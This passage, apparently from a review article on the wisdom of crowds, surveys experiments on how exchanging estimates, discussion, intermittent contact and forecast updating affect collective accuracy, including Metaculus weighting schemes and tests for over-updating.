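In all these experiments the researchers decided who saw whom. Outside the laboratory, people choose whom to listen to and can later choose someone else. Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds*, let participants do this. People in groups of 12 looked at 20 scatter plots and estimated how strongly the two variables were correlated. For the first ten rounds, some people got clear plots with many points while others got sparse or misleading ones, and nobody knew which kind they had. The researchers then reshuffled who got which kind.

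In the first experiment, with 719 people, everybody learned after each round how well they and others had done. In some groups, each person saw the answers of three others in a fixed network. In other groups, people could choose up to three others to follow and change their choice every round. Over the whole experiment, the groups that could choose had 18% lower error in their pooled estimate than the groups with fixed networks. In the last five rounds of each half, when people had had time to learn whom to follow, the groups that could choose had 40% lower error. The average answer of these groups also had 16% lower error than the best individual in the groups whose members worked alone.

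The networks became more centralised as the rounds went on, which would have been risky in the 2017 experiment. Here, though, people with more followers tended to perform better, with a correlation of 0.62 when everyone could see everyone's results. In a second experiment, which varied the feedback given to 702 people, the correlation was 0.3 when people saw only their own results and 0.2 when they saw none. Showing everyone's results reduced the groups' error by another 16% compared with showing people only their own.

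Two features of the design probably helped. The quality of a person's plots stayed the same for ten rounds, so past accuracy was a good guide to future accuracy, whereas skill at guessing calories barely predicts skill at counting sweets. People also learned the right answer within minutes. Forecasters of world events may wait months to find out who was right, so they would have much less evidence when choosing whom to follow.

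### When conversation helps and when it hurts

Most real groups talk instead of exchanging numerical estimates, and some people dominate the conversation. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát argue that an informal discussion therefore behaves like a centralised network, even when everyone can hear everyone else. This would help if talkative people were more accurate, but the correlation between talkativeness and accuracy was close to zero in their data, so the person who dominates a discussion is about as accurate as someone picked at random.

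The chance that a randomly picked person pulls the mean in the right direction is the share of people whose first answers are on the same side of the mean as the truth. Suppose three people answer 60, 100 and 170, giving a mean of 110. If the truth were 100, two of the three answers would be on the same side of the mean as the truth, so two of the three people would improve the group if they were dominant. If the truth were 150, only the person who answered 170 would be on the right side, and either of the other two would make the group worse.

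The researchers tested this in a preregistered experiment with 4,000 people, publishing their hypotheses and methods beforehand. In addition to the 100 groups that exchanged numbers, 100 groups of 20 discussed a question in a chatroom for three minutes. The researchers chose ten questions that would vary in whether most first answers fell on the truth's side. Discussion made the group's mean more accurate in 69% of groups when most first answers were on the truth's side, but in only 40% when they were not. Earlier data on chatroom discussions gave similar figures, 66% and 36%. Where the first answers lay made little difference for groups that exchanged only numbers.

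Groups improved more often when the most talkative person's first answer was on the same side as the truth, which fits the explanation. If the explanation is right, the effect should also have been larger in groups where a few people did most of the talking. It was, but the difference could easily have been due to chance, so the evidence for that step is weaker. The measure of success is also coarse, because it counts how often the mean improved and ignores by how much.

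This helps explain why experimenters have disagreed about discussion. Those who happen to pick questions on which most people start on the same side of the mean as the truth will find that discussion works, and those who pick the other kind will find that it does harm. This pattern is less useful to someone running a meeting, who doesn't know which side of the mean the truth is on, though experience with similar questions may give a hint. When a few wild overestimates have pulled the mean above the truth, as they did on all six Zurich questions, most people are on the same side as the truth.

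### Small groups that work things out

Some of the largest gains come from many small, separate discussions. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment on the audience of a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. A speaker asked 5,180 people eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first wrote down their own answers. They then formed groups of five and had a minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

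The main analysis covers the 280 groups with complete data, or 1,400 people. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers. Most of the error left after averaging 1,400 answers was shared, so the discussions must have reduced shared error. People reconsidering their answers alone cannot explain the gain, because the pooled answers to the four questions that groups did not discuss improved by less than 3%.

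Answers within each group became more alike after discussion, as in Zurich, but the groups' averages moved further apart. Navajas and colleagues found that pooling revised answers from people who each came from a different group gave 26% less error than pooling those of whole groups. The pooled revised answers of five people from five separate groups were more accurate than the pooled first answers of the whole audience. Discussion led members of a group to share errors, and some of these cancelled out across groups because the groups had talked separately.

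The comparison probably overstates the small groups' advantage somewhat, because it uses the crowd's mean, which wild guesses distort even though the researchers removed the most extreme ones. The crowd's median might have been harder to beat. Within groups, however, the agreed answers were also more accurate than the median of the five members' first answers and six other simple ways of combining them. In a follow-up with 100 students, participants said they had reached agreement mostly by sharing arguments and reasoning together, and rated averaging their estimates as much less important.

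The method has also worked for questions that nobody could yet answer. In a 2022 forecasting experiment with untrained members of the public, the average of two groups' agreed forecasts was more accurate than the average of 100 individual forecasts. The individuals' own forecasts also became more accurate after discussion.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano Charreau and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, looked at what groups say when they succeed. Their first study put 500 people into chatroom groups of four and repeated the Buenos Aires procedure. The groups' agreed answers had about 39% less error than the averages of their members' first answers. Ten people then read the conversations and rated how much each group had combined its members' guesses, and how much it had broken the problem into parts, estimated each part and combined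 the results. The physicist Enrico Fermi was famous for the second method.

One group was asked to guess the number of steps inside the Buenos Aires Obelisk. They compared it to a building of about 20 floors, argued over whether each floor would have 10 steps or 15, and agreed on 250. The true number is 206. Another group haggled over its members' first guesses and also ended up at 250, so single conversations prove little. Across all the conversations, groups that broke problems into parts had smaller errors, but the correlation was only about −0.2, and groups that choose this method might differ in other ways.

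To test cause and effect, the second study randomly assigned 60 groups to watch a video about either breaking the problem into parts or sharing and combining their guesses. Groups told to break the problem into parts had lower error, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. No groups talked as they liked without instruction, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference came from breaking the problem into parts helping and how much from the other instruction holding groups back.

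In the third study, 80 people used Fermi's method in groups of four and another 80 used it alone, writing out their reasoning. On the questions they worked through, people in groups improved by 0.69 standard deviations and people working alone by 0.28. So some of the benefit comes from the method and requires no exchange. The rest seems to come from reasoning with other people, who may know things that one person does not.

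### Agreement on the wrong answer

Discussion can also build agreement around a mistake. Psychologist Irving Janis used the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 as a leading example of groupthink, in which a group's wish to stay united keeps members from voicing doubts. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people gave obviously false answers to simple questions after hearing everyone else give them. Becker points out that case studies like Janis's cannot show that exchange does harm in general. He also distinguishes between going along with a group to avoid standing out and changing one's mind because others' answers are evidence. A 1955 experiment found that people conformed less when they exchanged answers anonymously than when they could see each other, which is a point in favour of the number-swapping methods.

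Seeing each other's answers can mislead a crowd even without social pressure. When a crowd shares a bias, each person who moves towards the common answer moves towards the bias. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, describe how this makes answers cluster more tightly around the wrong value, which looks like agreement. They propose using people's resistance to influence as a sign of who knows more. The proposal relies on the same link between accuracy and stubbornness as the averaging model, so it should fail on the same questions.

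Exchanging answers may be especially risky for yes-or-no questions. Becker's review of earlier research concludes that more confident people are more accurate on such questions only when the majority is already right. If most people are wrong, the most confident ones tend to be wrong too, and exchange could strengthen the mistake. Becker found no experiments that directly tested this in groups that only exchanged answers. Forecasters share probabilities, which give others more information than a yes or no.

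### What holds up

The experiments disagree less than their titles suggest, because exchange has several effects. It made answers more alike in every experiment that measured this, whether people swapped numbers or talked. It usually makes individuals more accurate. Whether it improves the pooled estimate depends on who gains influence, which varies with the network and the question. When people share just numbers, the group can only reweight the answers it already has. Conversation can also bring in facts and reasoning that weren't in anyone's first answer, as it seems to have done in the Good Judgment Project's teams.

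The findings with the most support are that individuals become more accurate and that their answers become less diverse. The advantage of averaging several small groups' agreed answers has also held up well. It appeared in the Buenos Aires audience, in the follow-up with students and in the chatrooms, and Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues cite three further studies that replicated it. Some of the same researchers worked on several of these experiments. The finding that discussion helps when most people start on the same side of the mean as the truth appeared in older data and then in the preregistered experiment.

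Other results are less secure. The larger 2021 experiment did not reproduce the 2017 finding that swapping numerical estimates reliably improves a decentralised group's mean. Almaatouq and colleagues got similar results in both of their experiments for their most successful arrangement, in which participants chose whom to follow and received full feedback, but both experiments used the same scatter-plot task. The evidence that groups are more accurate when told to break a problem into parts comes mainly from one experiment with 60 groups and a p-value of 0.04, so it needs a larger replication.

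## Is constant contact better than occasional contact?

Experiments on sharing answers usually vary whose answers people see but keep them in contact throughout, so they provide little evidence about how often people need to look. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, varied the frequency. Groups whose members saw each other's work only every third round did about as well on average as groups in constant contact, and more of the intermittent groups found the best possible answer.

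Their task was a route-finding puzzle, and averaging three routes across a map doesn't produce a useful answer. The researchers therefore judged each group by the average quality of its members' routes and by the best route any member found. Average quality corresponds to individual error in the estimation experiments, which have no equivalent of the best route.

### Seventeen attempts at a route

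People worked in groups of three on the travelling-salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest round trip that visits every city on a map. Each map had 25 cities. Participants had 17 rounds on each map, and in each round they had 50 seconds to build a route by clicking on the cities in order. They could always see their own previous route and its length.

The researchers randomly assigned groups to three conditions. In the constant condition, people also saw the other two members' latest routes and lengths in every round after the first. In the intermittent condition, they saw them only in rounds 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16, and in the third condition, never. Members did not know who the others were.

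A second set of trials repeated all three conditions, but let each person also see their own best route so far and reload it with a click. The two sets made up 514 trials, each consisting of one group's 17 rounds on one map. The same people took part in several trials, with different partners and under different conditions, so there were far fewer than 514 separate sets of people. The researchers allowed for this in their statistics.

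| | Constant contact | Intermittent contact | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that found the shortest route | 33.3% | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| Different routes tried per group (out of 51) | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.5 |
| Groups that found the shortest route when members could reload their best one | 39.1% | 39.3% | 38.1% |

All the routes submitted by a group's three members were, on average, as good with intermittent contact, when members saw each other's work five times, as with constant contact, when they saw it sixteen times. Routes were clearly worse with no contact. The typical route's extra length beyond the shortest possible route was roughly 40% larger in those groups than in the intermittent groups.

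The evidence on finding the shortest route is less decisive. The gap between 48.3% and 33.3% is statistically significant after adjustment for differences between maps and participants, but only with a p-value of about 0.03. The gap between 48.3% and 44.1% could easily be chance. The length of each group's best route, whether or not it was the shortest possible, gives firmer evidence that constant contact did harm. Best routes were longer in the constant groups than in either of the others, with p below 0.001 against the intermittent groups. Intermittent groups matched the better of the two alternatives on each measure, but there is no good evidence that they beat both on either measure.

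### Why the breaks helped

Improving a route means changing at least two legs together, because changing only one would leave an invalid round trip. A route can therefore be better than every small variation on it and still be much longer than the shortest one. People working alone often get stuck on such a route. People in constant contact in a group of three can escape by adopting the best route they see, but their partners do the same, and soon all three are making small changes to the same route.

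In the intermittent groups, members' routes became more alike in rounds with contact and less alike in rounds without it. The largest improvements came when contact resumed. Even the person with the group's best route improved then, although there was no better route to copy. Bernstein and colleagues found that these leaders were picking up correct legs from worse routes. For example, a leader with 21 of the 25 legs right can learn from a partner's longer route with only 18 right, if two of those 18 are missing from the leader's route. Leaders in constant contact saw fewer such legs because their partners' routes already resembled their own.

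The researchers also counted how often people had a nearly perfect route, with 22 or 23 correct legs, before their group had found the shortest one. This happened most often with constant contact, in 18.5% of rounds, but people then improved the route only 2.9% of the time. The figures were 10.6% and 8.9% with intermittent contact, and 8.0% and 7.1% with no contact. Multiplying each pair gives about five improvements on a nearly perfect route per thousand rounds with constant contact, nine with intermittent contact and six with none.

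Reloading had much the same effect as constant contact. It cut the number of different routes that groups tried by 20% to 29% and improved the routes' average quality. It also removed the advantage of the breaks. With reloading, people in the intermittent groups improved on a nearly perfect route only 2.2% of the time, the same rate as in the constant groups, and all three conditions found the shortest route in 38% to 39% of trials. People who can always go back to a good route tend to start from it, whether it is their own or a partner's. This comparison is a little weaker than the others because the reloading trials were a separate set.

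### Searching against copying

Lazer had studied this trade-off earlier, in a computer simulation he published with Friedman in 2007. Each simulated problem-solver held a solution made up of yes-or-no choices, and could copy a better solution from someone they were connected to or search by making small changes to their own. The researchers could set how much the value of one choice depended on the others. In Centola's example, switching the third choice in a string from no to yes raises the total score from 3 to 4 if the choices are independent, but lowers it from 1 to 0 if neighbouring choices interact. When choices were independent, well-connected groups did best because one person's discovery reached everyone quickly. When choices interacted, well-connected groups soon agreed on a mediocre solution, while poorly connected groups took longer but ended up with a better one.

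Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2023) reviewed several families of models in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* and argued that anything that keeps a group's solutions varied for longer tends to improve the final one. Occasional contact can do this, as can stubbornness and imperfect copying. These approaches take longer, so a group that needs an answer quickly may still be better off in constant contact.

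Some human evidence also supports the principle. Derex and Boyd (2016) had people combine ingredients into remedies, some of which became ingredients for better ones. Groups in which everyone could see everyone's discoveries tended to follow one line of development. Groups split into smaller units that met only occasionally could develop different lines and later combine them. According to Smaldino and colleagues, more than half of the split groups got past the limits of a single line, but none of the fully connected groups did.

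### A conflicting experiment

*Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) reports the opposite result. In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 searched for the highest-scoring point on a map with one main peak and many smaller ones, a landscape chosen because theory suggested that slow communication would help on it. Groups did better than people working independently, as expected, but networks that spread information quickly also did better than slow ones. The experiments varied who could see whom, not how often, so they don't directly contradict the route-finding experiment, but they do cast doubt on the usual explanation for its result.

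One possible reason is the task's difficulty. *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (2014) describes simulated groups solving travelling-salesperson problems with different numbers of cities. The network made a difference only on maps of moderate difficulty. Any group could solve an easy map, and on a very hard one, finding a promising route didn't help a group find the best one. The paper suggests that Mason and Watts's task may have been too easy or too hard for the network to matter. That could explain why the networks did not differ significantly in how often groups succeeded, but not why the better-connected groups scored higher overall.

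Other studies also found that the effect of contact depends on how hard the problem is. Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, had people guess numbers and see their neighbours' scores. Networks of local cliques did best on problems that needed broad searching, and networks with more long-range links did best on problems that needed less searching. *In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More* (2015) simulated researchers choosing between rival theories. Less contact helped only when learning was especially hard, with few researchers, small batches of data and little difference between the theories. Otherwise it slowed the researchers down.

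How people copy may matter more. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) reports simulations in which well-connected groups did better when members copied the most common solution among their contacts, and poorly connected groups did better when members copied the most successful person. Centola argues that the video game in an early test of the theory, evidently Mason and Watts's, encouraged players to follow the majority by showing them how popular each solution was. He also doubts that paid online participants are a good stand-in for professional researchers. But he is too dismissive in calling the findings inconsistent, since Mason and Watts reported a clear advantage for well-connected groups.

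People may also explore instead of copying. Smaldino and colleagues point out that Mason and Watts's participants kept trying different solutions even when everyone could see everyone else. A later study of a similar task found that players avoided repeating what their neighbours had tried, so more contact can reduce wasted effort.

Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) simulated a version of this idea in *Copy or collaborate?*, using the same kind of landscape as Mason and Watts. Sixteen simulated people each had one of 100 skills, which determined which improvements they could spot. When they copied, they moved to the position of a contact with a better solution. When they collaborated, they stayed where they were and learned what improvements their contacts could see from there. Groups that only copied did better when arranged in a line, with at most two contacts each, than when fully connected,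 and the reverse was true for groups that only collaborated. Fully connected groups that collaborated for at least one round and then switched to copying did well on both the best and the average solution.

*Impact of network structure on collective learning* describes a real experiment that comes close to the copying-only case. Data scientists competed to build statistical models. They could search only in small steps, and anyone who copied another person's solution had to copy all of it. Centola reports that half of the teams with slow networks found the best solution, while none of the teams with fast networks did. Together with Mason and Watts's result, this makes the distinction between copying and collaborating the most convincing explanation. It is still an explanation after the fact, since the two experiments also differed in participants, incentives and tasks.

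The route-finding experiment complicates the distinction between collaboration and copying. Leaders combined parts of different routes, which looks more like collaboration, yet constant contact still did harm, probably because it reduced the variety that made combining worthwhile. In the simulation by Akçakır and colleagues, people kept their different skills however much they talked, whereas members of a group of three in the route-finding experiment had no different routes left to combine once they all adopted the same one.

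Contact can also help with one part of a problem and hinder another. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2014) gave groups a puzzle modelled on the detective board game Clue. Groups in clustered networks, where a person's contacts are also in contact with each other, wasted less effort collecting the same facts twice but proposed fewer different theories about what the facts meant. Groups in the two most clustered networks solved the puzzle best, so here the more efficient search for facts outweighed the narrower range of theories.

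### Planned rounds: the Delphi method

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is a formal procedure for occasional exchange. A moderator asks a panel, usually of experts, for estimates and then sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with some of the reasons behind them. Members revise their own estimates in private, without knowing who gave which answer, and the cycle repeats for a few rounds. The moderator controls what information passes between members and how often.

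Rowe and Wright reviewed experiments on Delphi in 1999 and found that its panels were usually more accurate than both the plain average of people working alone and groups that talked freely. They warned that laboratory versions were often much simpler than the real method, for instance because they used students instead of experts. The Zurich experiment by Lorenz and colleagues resembles such a simplified version, since its students saw numbers without reasons. Exchange did not significantly improve the pooled answers in that experiment.

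Feedback in rounds does not protect a panel from a question that misleads most of its members. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* tested a structured procedure with limited discussion and found that its accuracy depended on how misleading the question was, as one would expect when panel members share a bias.

These tests don't show that Delphi works because of its pauses. A Delphi panel also differs from a free discussion in being anonymous and moderated, so any of these features could explain a better result. Separating their effects would take an experiment in which two anonymous, moderated panels got the same feedback, one in planned rounds and the other continuously.

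### How far the result reaches

No direct replication of the route-finding experiment seems to exist. Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026) write in *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* that earlier work generally favours intermittent over continuous sharing, but they cite only four studies. Only two of those, the route-finding experiment and one by Derex and Boyd, had human participants.

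Their own simulation suggests that looking for a fixed timetable may be a mistake. Ten simulated players combined elements to discover new ones, such as water and fire to make steam, and the group's score was the number of different elements it had found after 150 steps. A language model wrote and revised programs that controlled which players told each other about which combinations. One program increased sharing after the group made discoveries, reduced it when the group stalled, and told players only about combinations whose ingredients they lacked. The best programs from five searches beat the best of five standard schemes, which included periodic visits between pairs, by 33% on average. The researchers then replayed each program's exact timing and connections but picked the shared information at random, and the advantage disappeared. This suggests that the choice of information mattered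 more than the timing, at least among simulated players who follow simple rules.

Bernstein and colleagues tested only one timetable, contact every third round, with groups of three that spent about 14 minutes on each map. They can't say whether contact every second or sixth round would work better, or whether the best interval depends on group size. They expect breaks in contact to bring no benefit on simple problems, where there is little to explore, or on problems so irregular that part of one good solution is useless in another.

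A bigger obstacle to applying the result to forecasts is that the route-finders could see the length of every route, so they knew at once which was best. Forecasters can't be sure whose answer is best until the question resolves. The guessing games with groups of six are more relevant to numerical estimates, and in those games nearly all the gain in individual accuracy came with the first look at the others' answers. A few looks seem to give most of the benefit when a question has a fixed answer, but people also have to look again for news when it keeps changing the best available answer.

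## How quickly does a pooled forecast go out of date?

Forecasters need to return to a question as news comes in, but many seldom do. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 members of the Good Judgment Project who worked alone and could not see other people's forecasts. Questions stayed open for 110 days on average, and the average person made two forecasts on each. That person attempted 113 questions and changed their forecast on only 43. On any given day, a pooled forecast therefore mixes recent opinions with ones formed weeks earlier.

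### What an old forecast costs

Failing to update a forecast adds the square of the change in the right probability to the expected Brier score. That probability can change even without news. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening within four months, with the risk constant throughout. If it hasn't happened after two months, the chance that it will happen in the remaining two is 1 − √0.8, or about 10.6%. A forecast still at 20% is about 9 points too high, which adds only about 0.009 to the expected score. But if news moves the right probability from 30% to 80%, leaving the forecast at 30% adds 0.25, almost thirty times as much.

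Scores from Metaculus give some idea of the usual size of these shifts. In 2023 its pooled forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.127 six months before resolution, 0.112 one month before, and 0.092 at resolution. If forecasts are well calibrated, the fall in score between two dates equals the average squared movement of the right probability (proved below, with the test for over-updating). A typical movement was therefore about 12 percentage points over the first five months and 14 points over the last month. These figures are rough, because short questions have no forecast from six months before, so the averages cover different sets of questions. They still suggest that relying on a month-old forecast is much less of a problem early in a long question than near its end.

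On some questions the last few hours matter too. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares language models' forecasts with market prices at different times before questions resolve. Market prices reflected breaking news faster and were the most accurate shortly before resolution.

### Giving old forecasts less weight

Most contributors won't return on request, so forecasters who pool judgements usually give older forecasts less weight. Suppose ten people forecast 30% four weeks ago and three people forecast 80% today. The plain mean of the 13 forecasts is about 42%. If a forecast's weight halves every week, each old forecast now has a weight of 1/16, so the ten together have a weight of 0.625, compared with 3 for the new ones. The pooled forecast is then (0.625 × 30 + 3 × 80)/3.625, or about 71%.

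Discounting older forecasts more heavily also makes the pool rely on fewer people. If forecasters' individual errors are independent and equally large, a weighted mean is as noisy as the plain mean of a smaller group, whose size is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. When a forecast's weight halves every week, 13 people are equivalent to 4.3, so the random part of the squared error is three times as large.

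| A forecast's weight halves every | Pooled forecast | Effective number of contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Never (plain mean) | 42% | 13 |
| Four weeks | 49% | 11.6 |
| Two weeks | 57% | 8.3 |
| Week | 71% | 4.3 |
| Day | 80% | 3 |

Whether the old forecasts are worth keeping depends on how far the right probability has moved. Suppose that forecasts made at the same time scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 18 points. Scatter then gives the mean of the three new forecasts an expected squared error of 18²/3, or 108. Adding the ten old ones reduces that to about 25, but pulls the mean towards the old probability by 10/13 of the distance that the right probability has moved. The mean of all 13 is therefore more accurate than the mean of the new three only if the right probability has moved by less than about 12 points. Any error that all 13 people share affects both methods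 equally.

*The Wisdom of Timely Crowds* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Han, 2023) examines this trade-off between using recent forecasts, which tend to be more accurate, and keeping the crowd large enough. Its data come from volunteers in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, who predicted geopolitical events weeks or months ahead, and participants in the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, who predicted a few economic indicators, in some cases several years ahead. The chapter's two main methods of allowing for timing are to discount forecasts exponentially with age, as in the table, and to keep only the most recent 20%.

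The right share of recent forecasts to keep depends on the size of the crowd. Keeping the latest 20% leaves 200 forecasts out of a thousand, which is plenty, but only two out of ten. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026), which uses 694,442 Good Judgment Project forecasts, follows an earlier procedure that gives full weight to the most recent 72%. For forecasts that people rarely revise, *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) instead treats the crowd's belief as a hidden quantity that changes over time, and estimates it from whatever forecasts come in.

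Metaculus adjusts how it discounts old forecasts to the number of forecasters. According to Metaculus, it keeps only each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and takes a weighted median in which forecast number n has a weight proportional to e raised to the power √n. With 100 forecasters, the newest 12 have about half of the total weight, so if all 12 move to a higher probability than everyone else's, the pooled forecast moves with them. In general, when there are already N forecasters, about √N people need to forecast or update to change the result substantially, which means 10 people out of 100 and 20 out of 400. Because the discount depends on the number of newer forecasts, a forecast on a neglected question keeps its weight until someone else forecasts or updates.

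To deal with neglected forecasts, Metaculus by default withdraws a forecast once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed since it was made, unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it. Forecasters therefore have to return every ten days on a 100-day question and every six months on a five-year question. Reaffirming a 60% forecast shows that the person has looked again and still believes it, which can't be inferred from silence. The drawback is that withdrawal can move the pooled forecast when nobody has changed their mind. In one of the site's own examples, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the pooled forecast falls from 60% to 50% when the second withdraws.

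Stale forecasts may also distort comparisons between a crowd and its best members. A comment on *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, a forum post about Metaculus, suggests that the recency-weighted crowd may beat the top few forecasters largely because those forecasters' predictions are often out of date.

### Detecting when a crowd has changed its mind

Discounting older forecasts at a fixed rate requires a guess about how often news arrives. The rate will be too slow just after a coup and too fast in a month when nothing happens. *Kairosis* (Hassoun, MacKay and Powell, 2025) instead uses the forecasts themselves to estimate when the crowd last changed its mind.

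The calculation treats every past forecast as a possible turning point. For each one, it splits the record in two and counts how many forecasts on each side fall into each of five bands, 0–20%, 20–40% and so on. A split gets a high probability if the later forecasts cluster in a few bands and differ from the earlier ones. The calculation starts by assuming a one in ten chance of a turning point between any two consecutive forecasts, which favours recent splits when the data are unclear. Each forecast's weight is the probability that the most recent turning point came before it, and the pooled forecast is the weighted median.

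One question, opened in May 2017, was whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019. It received a burst of forecasts in early August, which were higher than the earlier ones. For a pooled forecast made on 10 October, the method gave forecasts since that burst a weight of 0.8 or more, and earlier ones less than 0.25. The burst would not have had this effect if the August forecasts had been distributed like the earlier ones. It coincided with news that Trump's campaign had handed documents to a Senate committee investigating Russian interference, though Hassoun and colleagues say they can't establish a link.

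They compared this method with three simpler ones on 650 Metaculus questions, which on average stayed open for 145 days and drew 893 forecasts. They scored each method at three points in a question's life.

| How the median weights past forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Equally | 0.143 |
| By kairosis | 0.137 |
| Most recent 20% only | 0.143 |
| Exponential decay | 0.151 |

Kairosis was about 4% better than the plain median, keeping only the most recent 20% of forecasts made no difference, and exponential decay was worse than no discounting. The formula for the effective number of contributors suggests why exponential decay did worse. Each forecast had 10% less weight than the next one, which is equivalent to relying on about 19 forecasts even when hundreds had come in. When a crowd is large and changes its mind slowly, this loses a lot of information and makes the pooled forecast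 only slightly more current.

The gain from kairosis would probably be smaller on a real platform. The data did not identify individual forecasters, so the plain median included forecasts that people had already replaced. Metaculus discards replaced forecasts and gives recent ones more weight, and Hassoun and colleagues did not compare kairosis with the site's own formula. Detecting a change of mind quickly also does not help when the crowd has moved in the wrong direction. In four of the eight questions the paper shows in detail, kairosis accurately followed a crowd that turned out to be wrong.

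### Do people who update often forecast better?

Weighting makes the most of the forecasts that come in, but people still have to supply new ones. Atanasov and colleagues studied how people revised their forecasts over the four years of the Good Judgment Project, using more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions. They measured how often people updated, how large their revisions were, and how often they re-entered the same number. To avoid circularity, they randomly split each person's questions in half, measured updating habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this with 50 different splits.

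People who made frequent, small revisions were the most accurate. On the doubled Brier scale, where always saying 50% scores 0.5, they averaged 0.29, while those who made infrequent, large revisions averaged 0.43. The other two combinations fell in between. The average revision was 20 percentage points. Among the "superforecasters", the top 2% of each year's forecasters, it was 11 points, and they made 5.1 forecasts per question instead of 2.0.

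How often people update and how much they change each time seem to reflect different strengths. People who made small revisions were more accurate from their first forecast, so they had less to correct. People who updated often were no more accurate than others at first, but their last forecasts were much better. They also logged in more, clicked on more news links and knew more about politics. This is what one would expect if frequent updating keeps a forecast from going stale, but it is a correlation. The researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to update more often, and people who follow the news closely will both update more and know more.

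Atanasov and colleagues did randomise training, giving about half of the forecasters roughly an hour of instruction in how to start from base rates, average several sources and revise in response to news. The training made them 8% to 10% more accurate. Their revisions were 12% smaller than those of untrained forecasters (p = 0.012), and they updated 15% more often, though the evidence for that difference is weaker (p = 0.075). The researchers estimate that smaller revisions account for 29% of the effect of training on accuracy and more frequent updating for 17%, though the 95% interval for the second figure includes zero.

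Training improved accuracy and made revisions smaller, but the experiment doesn't show that smaller revisions improved accuracy. The lesson on base rates could have produced better first forecasts, which then needed less revision. A simulation supports this reading. When the researchers shrank everyone's revisions by up to 30%, the last forecasts became up to 4% less accurate, and when they enlarged them by 20% to 30%, accuracy improved by 0.3%. Telling people to make smaller revisions would probably have made their forecasts less accurate. Atanasov and colleagues say much the same, though they also write that smaller revisions "boosted accuracy", which their design can't establish.

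Frequent updating may also stop helping at some point. Among 175 superforecasters, the link between frequency and accuracy was about a third weaker and not statistically significant, though this sample was smaller. In the main sample, re-entering the same forecast was associated with slightly worse accuracy. Reaffirmed forecasts may still be useful to the pool because they show which old opinions forecasters still hold.

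### Can people update too much?

A forecaster who reacts to every headline may do worse than one who ignores them all. It is hard to tell from a single question whether a forecast moved too much, because nobody knows what the right probability was on any given day. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin found a way to test for excessive movement across many questions.

The test relies on the fact that someone who expects to raise a forecast tomorrow should raise it today. Today's forecast, p₁, should therefore equal the average of the forecasts the person might make later, p₂. It follows that the expected squared change, the average of (p₂ − p₁)², equals the expected fall in uncertainty, which is p₁(1 − p₁) minus the average of p₂(1 − p₂). Both equal the average of p₂² minus p₁². *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) points out that this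 holds whatever process generates the news, so the test doesn't require knowing what the news was.

Suppose a forecast starts at 50%, rises to 70%, and the question then resolves. The initial uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the event happens, the squared movements add up to 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, and if it doesn't, they add up to 0.04 + 0.49 = 0.53. If 70% was the right figure, the average is 0.7 × 0.13 + 0.3 × 0.53 = 0.25, the same as the initial uncertainty. Someone who goes from 50% to 80% and back twice has a total movement of 0.61 by the time the question resolves. That could be justified once, if the news really did swing back and forth, but someone who does it question after question is reacting to noise.

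Atanasov and colleagues ran the test on their forecasters and found that forecasts moved too much on average. The excess was 0.074 for people who made large revisions and 0.006 for those who made small ones. People who updated often had a smaller excess (0.024) than people who updated rarely (0.044), so frequent updating was not the cause.

This result may not contradict the simulation, in which slightly larger revisions would have helped, because the test also picks up overconfident first forecasts. If someone starts at 95% when the right figure is 70%, the initial uncertainty is only 0.0475. Even if they never revise the forecast, the expected movement when the question resolves is 0.2725, so the test shows a large excess without any overreaction. Overconfident first forecasts followed by slightly too small revisions would fit both results.

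The test gives a milder result for Metaculus's pooled forecasts. Across 5,335 questions on the site up to March 2023, the average movement in the second half of the time each question was open was 0.0238, and the average fall in uncertainty was 0.0191. The forecasts moved about a quarter more than they should have, but question-by-question tests gave an average p-value of 0.43, which is no evidence against proper updating. It isn't strong evidence for proper updating either, because one question provides little evidence about whether its forecasts moved too much, and averaging thousands of weak tests wastes most of the data. Overreactions by individuals may also cancel out in a pool.

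Among 1,374 resolved Metaculus questions, Brier scores were worse when the pooled forecast moved more, with a correlation of 0.26. The most likely explanation is that these questions were harder, because surprising news both moves forecasts and makes the outcome hard to predict. The correlation therefore does not show that updating makes forecasts worse.

An average close to zero can also hide two opposite mistakes. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* finds that people read too much into weak evidence and too little into strong evidence. Most daily news about a forecasting question is weak evidence, so someone who checks every day has many chances to overreact to it, and may still adjust their forecast too little when something important happens.

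### How often contributors need to return

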